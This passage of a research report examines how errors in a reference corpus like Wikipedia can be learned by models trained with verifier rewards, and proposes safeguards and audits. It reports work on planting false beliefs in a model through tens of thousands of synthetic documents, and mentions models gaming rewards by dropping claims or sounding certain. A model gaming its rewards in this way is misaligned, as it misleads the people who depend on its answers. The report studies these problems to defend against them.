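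The improvement from random rewards is harder to explain. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and that Qwen's gains largely vanished on a 2025 contest. Shao and colleagues proposed that a limit on the size of each update strengthens habits the model already has, such as solving problems by writing code. Others suspect that Qwen had seen the test. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could reconstruct the rest of the problem 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, doubt both explanations because they think the effect of the update limit is too small and they found gains in other models as well.

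*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) offers a newer account that emphasizes the prompt. Researchers trained a model with random rewards on meaningless strings of text, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a math problem. This suggests the instruction brings out useful behavior, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

On any of these accounts, the rewards strengthened a skill or a memory that the model already had, rather than teaching it mathematics. A model can't work out the date of one dukedom from a general skill, and random rewards, unlike a wrong answer key, favor neither 1515 nor 1492 on average.

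Training a model on some facts can still improve its recall of others. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to answer factual questions without written reasoning. They removed test questions about facts that also appeared in the training set. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, still rose from 30.15% to 46.39%. Before this training, the model could usually find the same answers when given 256 attempts, so training had mostly made it better at recalling what it already knew.

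Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues found a similar effect in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025). They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on obscure facts, then tested it on well-documented ones it had previously failed to recall. Its accuracy rose from 0% to 10.1%, compared with 0.96% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

So correct rewards on other questions could make 1515 more likely while the wrong reward makes 1492 more likely. None of these experiments shows which effect would be stronger. A developer who looked only at average accuracy might not notice the problem. If training raised correct answers from 300 to 460 in 1,000, and ten of the remaining wrong answers were errors learned from the key, the developer would see only a large improvement.

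Yang, Zang and colleagues also tried training only on questions whose correct answer had not appeared in any of 128 samples before training. These were about 18% of the training questions, but training on them alone produced about 83% of the full improvement, because the correct answer occasionally turned up during training and the rewards then made it more common. All the official answers were meant to be correct, but the same process could amplify a rare error. In theory a rare error grows slowly at first, but this result suggests that it can still turn up and become common over a long training run.

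### When a model outgrows its teacher

There is also evidence that a model can be more accurate than the labels it learns from. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained large models on answers from smaller, less accurate ones. In the best-known version, GPT-2 labeled the data for GPT-4. The large models often became more accurate than the smaller ones because they had already learned much about the tasks and did not copy every mistake.

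*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) gives a formula for this improvement in a simplified setting where the models predict numbers:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

The misfit is how far the student's predictions remain from the teacher's labels after training. If the teacher's average squared error is 10 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 6. A student that reproduces every label has a misfit of zero, so the formula doesn't guarantee any improvement. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) similarly concludes, for a different setting, that a student corrects its teacher when it can't fit the teacher's mistakes without making other errors.

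This protects a model much better against a faulty rule than against a single wrong entry. If a teacher mislabels every sentence that contains a double negative, a student that understands negation would have to distort a skill it uses everywhere, but it has to change only one answer to learn the wrong date of 1492 for one dukedom. Burns and colleagues also suspect that a strong model will generalize less well when it can easily imitate its teacher's mistakes.

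Conflict with other facts, like firm earlier learning, could help a model reject a wrong entry. If the infobox had dated the title to 1482, ten years before the first duke's birth, a model that had learned how births and titles relate might reject the date. The year 1492 is harder to reject because a family could in principle receive a title in the year an heir was born.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues saw a temporary benefit of this kind in mathematics. When half the answers in the key were wrong, the model at first improved almost equally on correctly and incorrectly labeled problems, because what it learned from the correctly labeled ones helped it with the others. Later in training, its performance on the incorrectly labeled problems fell behind.

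### False facts in training documents

A model can also learn an error from its training documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how firmly false claims take hold in a model trained on documents that treat them as true. For each of 24 claims, they used AI to write about 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages. They mixed these with the same number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture.

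One false claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. When the researchers gave the model tasks that depended on the claim indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven, it generally used the false temperature. Most false claims also survived when the researchers told the model that it had been trained on something false, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference.

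Training did not fully instill claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this law in physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Training was more effective with plausible claims. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity. The probes failed to separate three of five plausible false claims about past events from true statements.

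A wrong date for an obscure title is a plausible claim of this kind. But 40,000 documents is far more than one infobox and the websites that copied it, so these results show what is possible, not what a typical Wikipedia error does. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that when claims in the training text conflict, models learn the one that appears more often or comes from a source that looks more trustworthy. The truth about well-known subjects should usually appear more often, but models could still learn Wikipedia's error if Wikipedia looks more trustworthy than other sources.

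No one appears to have published a test of whether later training removes these planted facts. The debates and warnings did not change the model's weights, so a fact that survived them might not survive training on a few thousand documents with the correct information.

### Training repeatedly on AI text

A 2024 Nature paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues brought wide attention to model collapse, the decline that repeated retraining can cause. They trained a series of models, each on text generated by the one before. Rare words and facts disappeared first, because a model can't learn what its training sample happens to leave out.

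The decline is much smaller if developers keep the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares two ways of retraining a simple statistical model. If E₁ is the error of the first model, then after n generations

replacing the old data: error = n × E₁

keeping all the data: error ≤ (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E₁

After ten generations, the error is 10 times E₁ in the first case and at most 1.55 times E₁ in the second. The second figure never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this limit to other statistical models.

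*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic, concluding that the harm generally persists unless the share of AI data shrinks toward zero. It compares a mixture of human and AI data with the same amount of purely human data and finds the mixture worse, whereas the result above shows that errors need not keep growing. Developers who keep their human text can therefore probably avoid a steady decline, but the AI text they add may still make their models somewhat worse.

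Keeping the original data does not correct errors that were already in it. An archive of Wikipedia from before ChatGPT would keep later models from losing rare words and obscure subjects, but it would also preserve any wrong dates it contained.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have rewarded a model for agreeing with a corpus that contains known errors and then counted how many of those errors the model adopted. *DREAM* (2026) comes closest, with a test of a scoring method. The researchers wrote 15 pairs of claims, one true and one false, and gave every claim a source that supported it. They then replaced the true claims with false ones, a few at a time. A score that checked claims only against their sources did not change, even when every claim was false. Used as a reward, that score would have given a model no reason to prefer true claims, but the researchers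 did not train a model with it.

The missing experiment could begin with about 900 facts that each have one correct answer, confirmed from sources outside Wikipedia. For each fact, the researchers would choose a plausible false answer and then toss a coin. Heads would mean replacing the true answer with the false one everywhere in a copy of Wikipedia, and tails would mean leaving the fact alone. They would then train a model with rewards from a verifier that uses the edited copy. Only the verifier should see this copy, because otherwise the model could learn the errors by reading them. The main result would be

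adoption = rise in false answers for edited facts − rise in false answers for unedited facts

The subtraction removes changes that training would have caused anyway, as in the trial with Irish court decisions. Four comparison runs would help to explain the result:

| Comparison run | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Rewards based on the unedited copy | How the same facts fare with a correct key |
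| Random rewards | What training does without any information about the facts |
| Rewards flipped at random, as often as the edits make them wrong | Whether consistent errors do more harm than random ones |
| Ordinary training on the edited pages, with no rewards | How much a model learns from reading the errors |

Suppose that after training the model gives the chosen false answer for 5% of the unedited facts and 10% of the edited ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 430 facts in each group. Separate results for facts the model knew well, knew slightly and hardly knew at all would require three times as many, or nearly 2,600 in total. If errors might affect about 2% of a real corpus, the researchers could match that rate by mixing 430 edited facts into a training set of about 21,500 questions. They should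 also repeat the training several times with new coin tosses, because all the facts in one run share the same model, and chance variation in its training can affect many of them at once.

The verifier's mistakes could hide the effect. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), the program that checked claims against Wikipedia pages correctly judged 83.1% of human-labeled claims in biographies. If it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects claims equally often, the reward gap is 0.66 instead of 1. The researchers would need to record how the verifier scored each edited fact, or they could conclude that the model resisted the errors when the verifier had failed to reward them.

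Before and after training, they should ask about each fact many times, in wording not used in training, and count four kinds of answer: the correct one, the chosen false one, any other false answer and a refusal. A rise in refusals would mean that the wrong key had taught the model to avoid answering instead of teaching it the error. Finally, they could correct the edited copy and continue training for the same number of updates. The remaining share of false answers would show how much of the damage a corrected snapshot can undo.

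## Safeguards for training with a verifier

A developer can guard against errors in the reference corpus when preparing the corpus, looking up evidence, setting the reward, and testing the trained model. Researchers have tested few of these safeguards on answer keys that contain errors. Gupta and Joshi report that researchers tested nearly every published fix for verifier errors against only one kind of error. Rechecking the answers was the only remedy that worked for wrong reference answers. That is expensive, so most safeguards either help decide which answers to recheck or limit the damage from errors in the rest. Proposals labeled "original" are new combinations of published ideas, and nobody appears to have tested them.

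### Preparing the corpus

Researchers already train with frozen snapshots, mainly so that others can repeat their work. A snapshot from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would contain almost no chatbot text and would cost nothing extra. But it would bring back every error that editors have corrected since then. A copy from early 2022, for example, still contains the false claim that Alan MacMasters invented the toaster.

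An original proposal is to compare the old snapshot with the current Wikipedia, claim by claim:

| Old snapshot | Current Wikipedia | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the claim | Makes the same claim | Use it |
| Makes the claim | Gives another value or drops the claim | A person reads the edit that changed it |
| Doesn't mention it | Makes the claim | Use it only if its source is older than the claim |

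This comparison would catch the toaster hoax but miss the 1492 date for the dukedom of Châtellerault, which was in Wikipedia by 2021 and still there in 2025. Because many changes are updates, such as new population figures, reviewers would also spend much of their time separating these from corrections.

A developer could also accept only passages that have stood for, say, 30 days. Patrolling editors made almost all of their corrections to Magnus's planted fibs within eight hours, so this delay would keep out most of the errors they catch. In the earlier illustration, however, short-lived errors made up only 90 of the 10,090 errors in a snapshot, so the delay would remove less than 1% of the total. It is more useful against people who time false edits to a snapshot, and Carlini and colleagues proposed a similar delay for that purpose.

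A waiting period also holds back corrections. If an editor changed 1492 to 1515 last week, a rule that accepts only old text would reject the right date and might restore the wrong one. It would be safer to treat any recently changed claim as unsettled. Age is also weak evidence of truth, since the composer who never existed stayed in the corpus for more than 17 years.

#### Tracing a claim to its origin

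A program can search an article's edit history for the date a claim first appeared and compare it with the publication date of the source now cited. A source older than the Wikipedia claim can't have copied the claim from Wikipedia. The BBC article about the Casio F-91W fails this test because it came out in 2011, and the wrong year had been in Wikipedia since 2009. The newspapers that printed "Wilhelm" also fail, because they did so a day after the name appeared in Wikipedia. People who investigate citogenesis make this comparison by hand. Running it across a whole corpus before training is this report's own proposal.

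Claims that fail the test should count as unverified, not refuted, because a source can be newer than the sentence it supports. A 2020 biography that draws on archives is a good source for a sentence written in 2015. Claims that pass may still be false, since old books contain mistakes and copy from one another. The test can't be applied to a claim with no footnote, such as the 1492 date, and it doesn't check whether the source supports the claim. Somebody has to read the source to find that out, and lack of support is the most common failure in AI-written passages.

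#### Flagging contradictions

A tool such as CLAIRE can look for contradictions before training starts. Its developers tested it as an aid for editors and annotators, not as a filter for training data, but their results can be used to estimate the review time. CLAIRE flagged 6.3% of random facts. At that rate, a training set of 21,500 claims would produce about 1,350 flags, and a reviewer spending 6.5 minutes on each would need nearly 150 hours. AI developers could avoid this review by setting aside every flagged claim, but almost half of the flags would be false alarms. It takes much less work to keep the warning tags that Wikipedia's editors have already added, which AI developers usually strip out.

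### Counting sources instead of repetitions

When a verifier finds several pages that agree, it needs to check whether they are independent sources. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) illustrates this problem with a premature obituary of Steve Jobs, one of several false reports that had spread across the web.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, developed an algorithm that detects copying from shared mistakes. Their example has five websites that list where five computer scientists work:

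| Researcher | Site A | Site B | Site C | Site D | Site E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

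Only site A is right about everyone. Sites D and E copied from C, so a simple majority vote gets Dewitt, Carey and Halevy wrong.

Two careful websites will often agree, because each question has only one right answer. But there are many possible wrong answers, so two sites rarely make the same mistake independently. Let e be the chance that a site's own entry is wrong, n the number of possible wrong answers, and c the share of entries that a copier copies. Each entry then multiplies the odds that one site copied from the other by

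shared right answer: 1 − c + c / (1 − e)

shared wrong answer: 1 − c + c·n / e

different answers: 1 − c

If e is 0.2, n is 100 and c is 0.8, these factors are 1.2, about 400, and 0.2. Sites C and D share two right answers and three wrong ones, which multiplies the odds of copying by about 92 million. Sites A and B share three right answers and differ on two, which multiplies the odds by 0.07.

The calculation depends on knowing which answers are wrong, but the algorithm is supposed to find that out, so it works in rounds. It first estimates the copying while allowing that any answer could be right or wrong, then holds a vote in which likely copies count for less. It uses the winning answers to improve its estimate of the copying, and repeats these steps until the answers stop changing. In the example, the three votes for Washington shrink to 1.25 and the two for Google to 1.85, so the algorithm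 gets Halevy's entry right. It gets Carey's entry right only when it also gives more weight to sites that seem accurate.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on 24,364 listings from 877 online bookstores, which often disagreed about a book's authors. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books. Majority voting got 71% of the author lists right and copy detection got 83%. Adding estimates of each store's accuracy and allowing for similar spellings raised this to 89%.

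The method has trouble detecting copying when sites copy fewer of their entries or copy from an accurate source. In a simulation, the researchers counted how many dishonest sites it would take to overturn one true entry in a group of 25 ordinary sites. It took about 500 when the dishonest sites copied 80% of their other entries from a shared source, but only six when they copied half and made up the rest, because they then looked independent. Four were enough if the site they copied was otherwise completely accurate. Both weaknesses matter for AI-written text, because a chatbot's travel guide may well mix facts from many places and get nearly all of them right, which makes a copied error hard to detect.

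No published factuality reward appears to use copy detection. Copy detection works on tables of comparable entries, so a program would first have to extract them from ordinary prose. It also needs many entries per source, and a short guide may contain only two or three dates. Known Wikipedia errors could help identify copies when a source has so few entries. A website that wrongly says Casio released the F-91W in 1991 very likely took the year from Wikipedia, directly or indirectly, so its agreement with Wikipedia on other points should count for little. Using a list of such errors to identify copies is an original proposal.

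### Setting the reward

#### A "disputed" verdict

Another original proposal is to give the verifier an extra verdict, "disputed", for claims that some credible passages in the corpus support and others contradict. Such a claim would earn neither a reward nor a penalty. In the Châtellerault article, the infobox supports 1492 and the running text supports 1515, so the verifier would mark both dates as disputed and any other year as refuted.

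Suppose a supported date earns +1, a refuted one −1 and a disputed one 0. Of 16 answers, ten say 1515, four say 1492 and two say 1500. The advantages, which determine how strongly training reinforces each answer, depend on the verdict:

| Answer | Verifier reads only the infobox | Verifier reads only the running text | Verifier reads both and says "disputed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1515 | −0.58 | +0.77 | +0.38 |
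| 1492 | +1.73 | −1.29 | +0.38 |
| 1500 | −0.58 | −1.29 | −2.65 |

The disputed verdict moves the model away from 1500 but gives the other two dates the same advantage. If the model hadn't sampled a third date, all the rewards would be 0 and it would learn nothing from the question. Either way, the choice between 1492 and 1515 depends on the model's earlier training. The date it already gives more often may gain a little, since training reinforces it in more answers. The verdict therefore doesn't help a model that was mostly wrong, though it protects one that was mostly right.

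When scoring longer answers, the verifier has to leave disputed claims out of the count. If it counted them as unsupported, an answer with two supported claims and a disputed date would score 2/3, while the same answer without the date would score 2/2, so the model would learn to drop the date. If the verifier leaves the date out of the count, both answers score 2/2.

With this rule, the developer gives up right verdicts along with wrong ones. If the verifier would have found the running text 70% of the time, a disputed verdict reduces the reward gap in favor of 1515 from 0.8 to 0. Vandals could also exploit the rule by adding a false sentence to make a settled fact look disputed, so each side of a dispute should need a source that passes the checks above. Training might favor vague wording if the verifier tended to class it as disputed. If every page gave 1492, the verifier would find no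 dispute and the rule would not help.

When sources have a real disagreement, as they do about Angelica Balabanoff's birth year, the best answer is to report it. The verifier could reward giving both years and stating that sources differ, because the corpus supports that statement.

#### Neutral reward for abstaining

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a model +1 for a right answer, 0 for saying it didn't know, and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has probability p of being right, guessing scores 2p − 1 on average, which is better than saying it doesn't know only when p is above one half.

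They trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave it retrieved documents to read. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and right ones rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. A reward that treated abstaining as a wrong answer produced more right answers (60.3%) but also twice as many wrong ones (39.5%). The researchers then varied the reward for abstaining:

| Reward for abstaining | Guessing pays if p is above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
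|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the abstention reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced right answers by about one per 100 questions and wrong answers by more than seven. Raising it from 0 to +0.5 reduced right answers by another six per 100 and wrong answers by fewer than four. On questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with a reward of 0 abstained 84.5% of the time.

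This is strong evidence that a neutral reward reduces guessing, but the reward still depends on the answer key. If the correct date is 1515 but the key has 1492, and 12 of 16 answers are 1515 while four are "I don't know", the correct answers earn −1 and the others earn 0. Training then teaches the model to say it doesn't know a date that it knew. If any answer is 1492, it earns more than both the correct answers and "I don't know".

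#### Confidence in each claim

A model may be more confident in some claims in a long answer than in others. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) trained a model to give a confidence between 0 and 1 for every atomic claim, so that a user can drop the claims below a chosen level. In the training examples, claims supported by retrieved evidence had a confidence above 0.8, claims with inconclusive evidence had about 0.5, and unsupported claims had close to 0.

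In a later stage, a supported claim received a reward of 0.4 and an unsupported one −0.6, so including a claim increased the expected reward only if the claim was more than 60% likely to be judged supported. The software did not apply this reward to the words that expressed confidence. Otherwise, the model could have learned to sound certain about everything.

In biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, compared with 47.1% for Meta's web-search reward. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.124 to 0.189 in biographies, but shrank from 0.162 to 0.136 on FactBench, a broader set of questions.

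In this training, an answer counts as correct when it matches the retrieved evidence. If the evidence gives 1492, a perfectly calibrated model will be confident about 1492, even if that is wrong. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) met a similar limit in *FAITH*, where they based part of the reward on the model's own consistency. They asked each question six times and compared the answers with the official one. By their rules, a model that answered 1515 all six times would count as lacking the knowledge if the official answer was 1492.

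#### Weighting the evidence

Verifiers sometimes accept a claim because it sounds plausible, whatever the evidence says. *FARCA*, the method that removes the best piece of evidence and checks the claim again, reduces the influence of such verdicts. The verifier scores a claim from −1 (contradicted) to +1 (supported), with 0 as neutral. If Δ is the change in score after the removal, the verdict gets the weight

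w = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Δ − 0.16) / 0.2))

A verdict that hardly changes gets a weight of about 0.3, and one that changes a lot gets a weight close to 1. In a pilot study, people checked the verdicts of three verifiers, and all three were more accurate where the verdict had changed more. The researchers also trained a small Qwen model on Wikipedia passages. Its average score on four tests of factual accuracy was 25.4% with the weights and 24.4% without them. The gain is modest, and the method requires a second check of every claim.

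FARCA measures whether a verdict depends on a passage, not whether the passage is true. Suppose the verifier reads the infobox and scores 1492 at +0.9. With the infobox removed, it finds no evidence for or against 1492, and the score drops to 0. That change of 0.9 gives a weight of 0.98, so the wrong verdict counts almost in full. If the verifier instead uses the running text once the infobox is removed, the score flips to −0.9 and the weight is even higher.

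That flip could be useful, though, because when removing one passage turns "supported" into "contradicted", the corpus almost certainly contains conflicting passages. This report's own proposal is to mark such claims as disputed instead of giving them the greatest weight. FARCA already calculates both scores, so this would require almost no extra computation.

#### Correcting for known error rates

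A developer who knows how often a verifier is wrong can adjust the rewards to compensate. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, used the formula

corrected reward = (r − b) / (1 − a − b)

where r is the original reward, a is the rate at which the verifier rejects true claims, and b is the rate at which it accepts false ones. If both rates are 20%, an accepted claim gets 1.33 and a rejected one −0.33. A true claim then averages 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1 and a false one averages 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. GRPO normally rescales rewards in a way that would cancel this adjustment, so the researchers changed that step as well.

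The correction raised a small Llama model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 52.5% to 59.2%. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates by setting aside about 1,500 problems with known answers, a fifth of the training problems.

The correction works for random errors but makes systematic ones worse. If the verifier always accepts the wrong date, 1492, and always rejects the right one, 1515, the corrected rewards are 1.33 for 1492 and −0.33 for 1515. The wrong date's advantage grows from 1 to 1.67.

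Separate error rates for each claim would solve the problem in principle. For the dukedom, a and b are both 1, and the formula becomes 1 − r, which reverses the verdict. But anyone who knew these rates would already know that Wikipedia had the date wrong.

### Auditing the trained model

A test built from the training corpus can't show whether a model has learned that corpus's errors. An original proposal is to test for them with a hidden set of several hundred claims that the training snapshot gets wrong, each paired with a correct answer that experts have confirmed from outside sources.

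Edit histories could supply many of these claims, because they show which errors editors have corrected since the snapshot date. Others could come from contradictions that people have confirmed. Both groups contain only errors that somebody has noticed, so experts should also check random claims from obscure articles. The set also needs some claims that the snapshot gets right, or a model could pass by always contradicting Wikipedia.

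The developer would ask the model about each claim before and after training, and calculate

errors learned = claims with the corpus's error only after training / claims without that error before training

Suppose the set has 400 wrong claims, and the model repeats 60 of them before training and 100 afterwards. If it picked up 50 errors and dropped 10, it learned about 15% of the 340 it didn't repeat before. The totals alone would show only the net rise of 40. To show that the reward caused the change, the developer would also have to train a copy of the model with the errors corrected in the answer key.

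A developer could use the audit result to decide when to stop training. Chen and colleagues stopped training with the binary reward if their model lost more than 10% on any test of general ability, and a developer could set a similar limit on learned errors. But a developer who keeps choosing the version with the best audit score will gradually fit the model to the audit, so half of the claims should stay unused until the end.

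The main requirement is expert time. At one hour per claim, 400 claims would take 400 hours, and claims that require an afternoon in an archive would take several times as long.

#### Where to spend the experts' time

Occasional expert checks during training may not be enough. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers replaced a faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. With the perfect verifier at every tenth step, the model still learned more slowly, and preventing collapse required it at every second step. No company could afford to have historians check half of a training run. Scattered corpus errors should require less frequent checks, though, because the faulty verifier in the experiment rewarded a trick that worked on every question.

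Choosing which problems to label matters more. In another experiment they review, models trained on their own majority answers, a method prone to collapse. Correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented the collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose problems at random.

An original way to target the checks on a corpus is to sample 16 of the model's answers to each question before training, and send experts the questions on which the model consistently disagrees with the key, such as when 12 of the 16 answers are 1515 and the key has 1492. The model will often be wrong, so its answer should never replace the key automatically. This method also can't find errors that the model shares with Wikipedia, and there may be many, because Wikipedia is part of its training text.

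#### Getting corrections back

The developer could correct errors without changing the frozen snapshot by publishing a numbered list of corrections that the verifier checks first. Other researchers could still repeat the experiment by using the same snapshot and version of the list. The developer could then continue training with the corrected key and run the audit again. Both steps are original proposals.

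Someone should also report each error to Wikipedia by explaining it on the article's discussion page and citing a published source. A person should write the explanation because Wikipedia has rules against chatbot text and because AI tools sometimes flag errors that aren't there, as Bayer found. If the only evidence is an unpublished archive document, an expert may have to publish the finding first, as the case of the Casio watch suggests.

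Reporting an error makes it public, so later models may learn the correction from the web, which would make the audit too easy. The developer would have to replace each claim after reporting it. Keeping known errors secret to protect the audit would be worse, since Wikipedia's readers would go on seeing them.

### Who decides what is true

All these checks depend on somebody's judgment, and experts make mistakes. One of Nature's reviewers wrongly corrected the name of an Italian town that Britannica had right. A reader could fairly object that an audit only replaces one authority with another.

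The objection is partly right, and simple arithmetic shows when it matters. Suppose the corpus is right about 98% of claims and an expert is right about 95%, their mistakes are independent, and there are only two possible answers. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

corpus right, expert wrong: 0.98 × 0.05 = 4.9%

corpus wrong, expert right: 0.02 × 0.95 = 1.9%

The corpus is therefore right in 72% of their disagreements, so an expert who answers from memory shouldn't overrule it. But an expert who checks the original documents and is right 99.5% of the time is right in 80% of the disagreements. When two independent experts who are each right 95% of the time agree with each other against the corpus, they are right in 88% of cases. The archive staff who checked the German Wikipedia similarly counted an error only when two of them were convinced.

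An audit can therefore rely on fallible people, provided they work from evidence outside the corpus and publish it so that others can challenge them. This works well for the date of a dukedom, which a royal letter can settle, but less well for contested questions such as who won a conflict, where experts may differ because of their politics or their definitions. The accurate verdict on those questions is often "disputed", and a developer who chooses one answer is taking a side.

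To address the wider problem of AI systems making false statements, Owain Evans and colleagues proposed in *Truthful AI* (2021) that the systems should have to avoid "negligent falsehoods" and that institutions should evaluate them before and after release. They also warned that political interests could capture those institutions and use them for censorship and propaganda. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024) that companies should have to align their models with the truth through open, democratic processes.

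Openness makes capture easier to detect, but a vote can't establish a historical fact such as when a king created a duchy. It makes more sense to use public processes to decide who runs the audits, what evidence counts and how people can appeal, and to leave individual facts to those who can examine the evidence. An original proposal is to have several institutions in different countries each maintain a hidden set of claims, with no single company or government choosing all the experts. Developers would publish their results on every set. If two institutions gave different answers to the same question, they would publish their evidence and leave the claim out of the score until they had resolved the disagreement.
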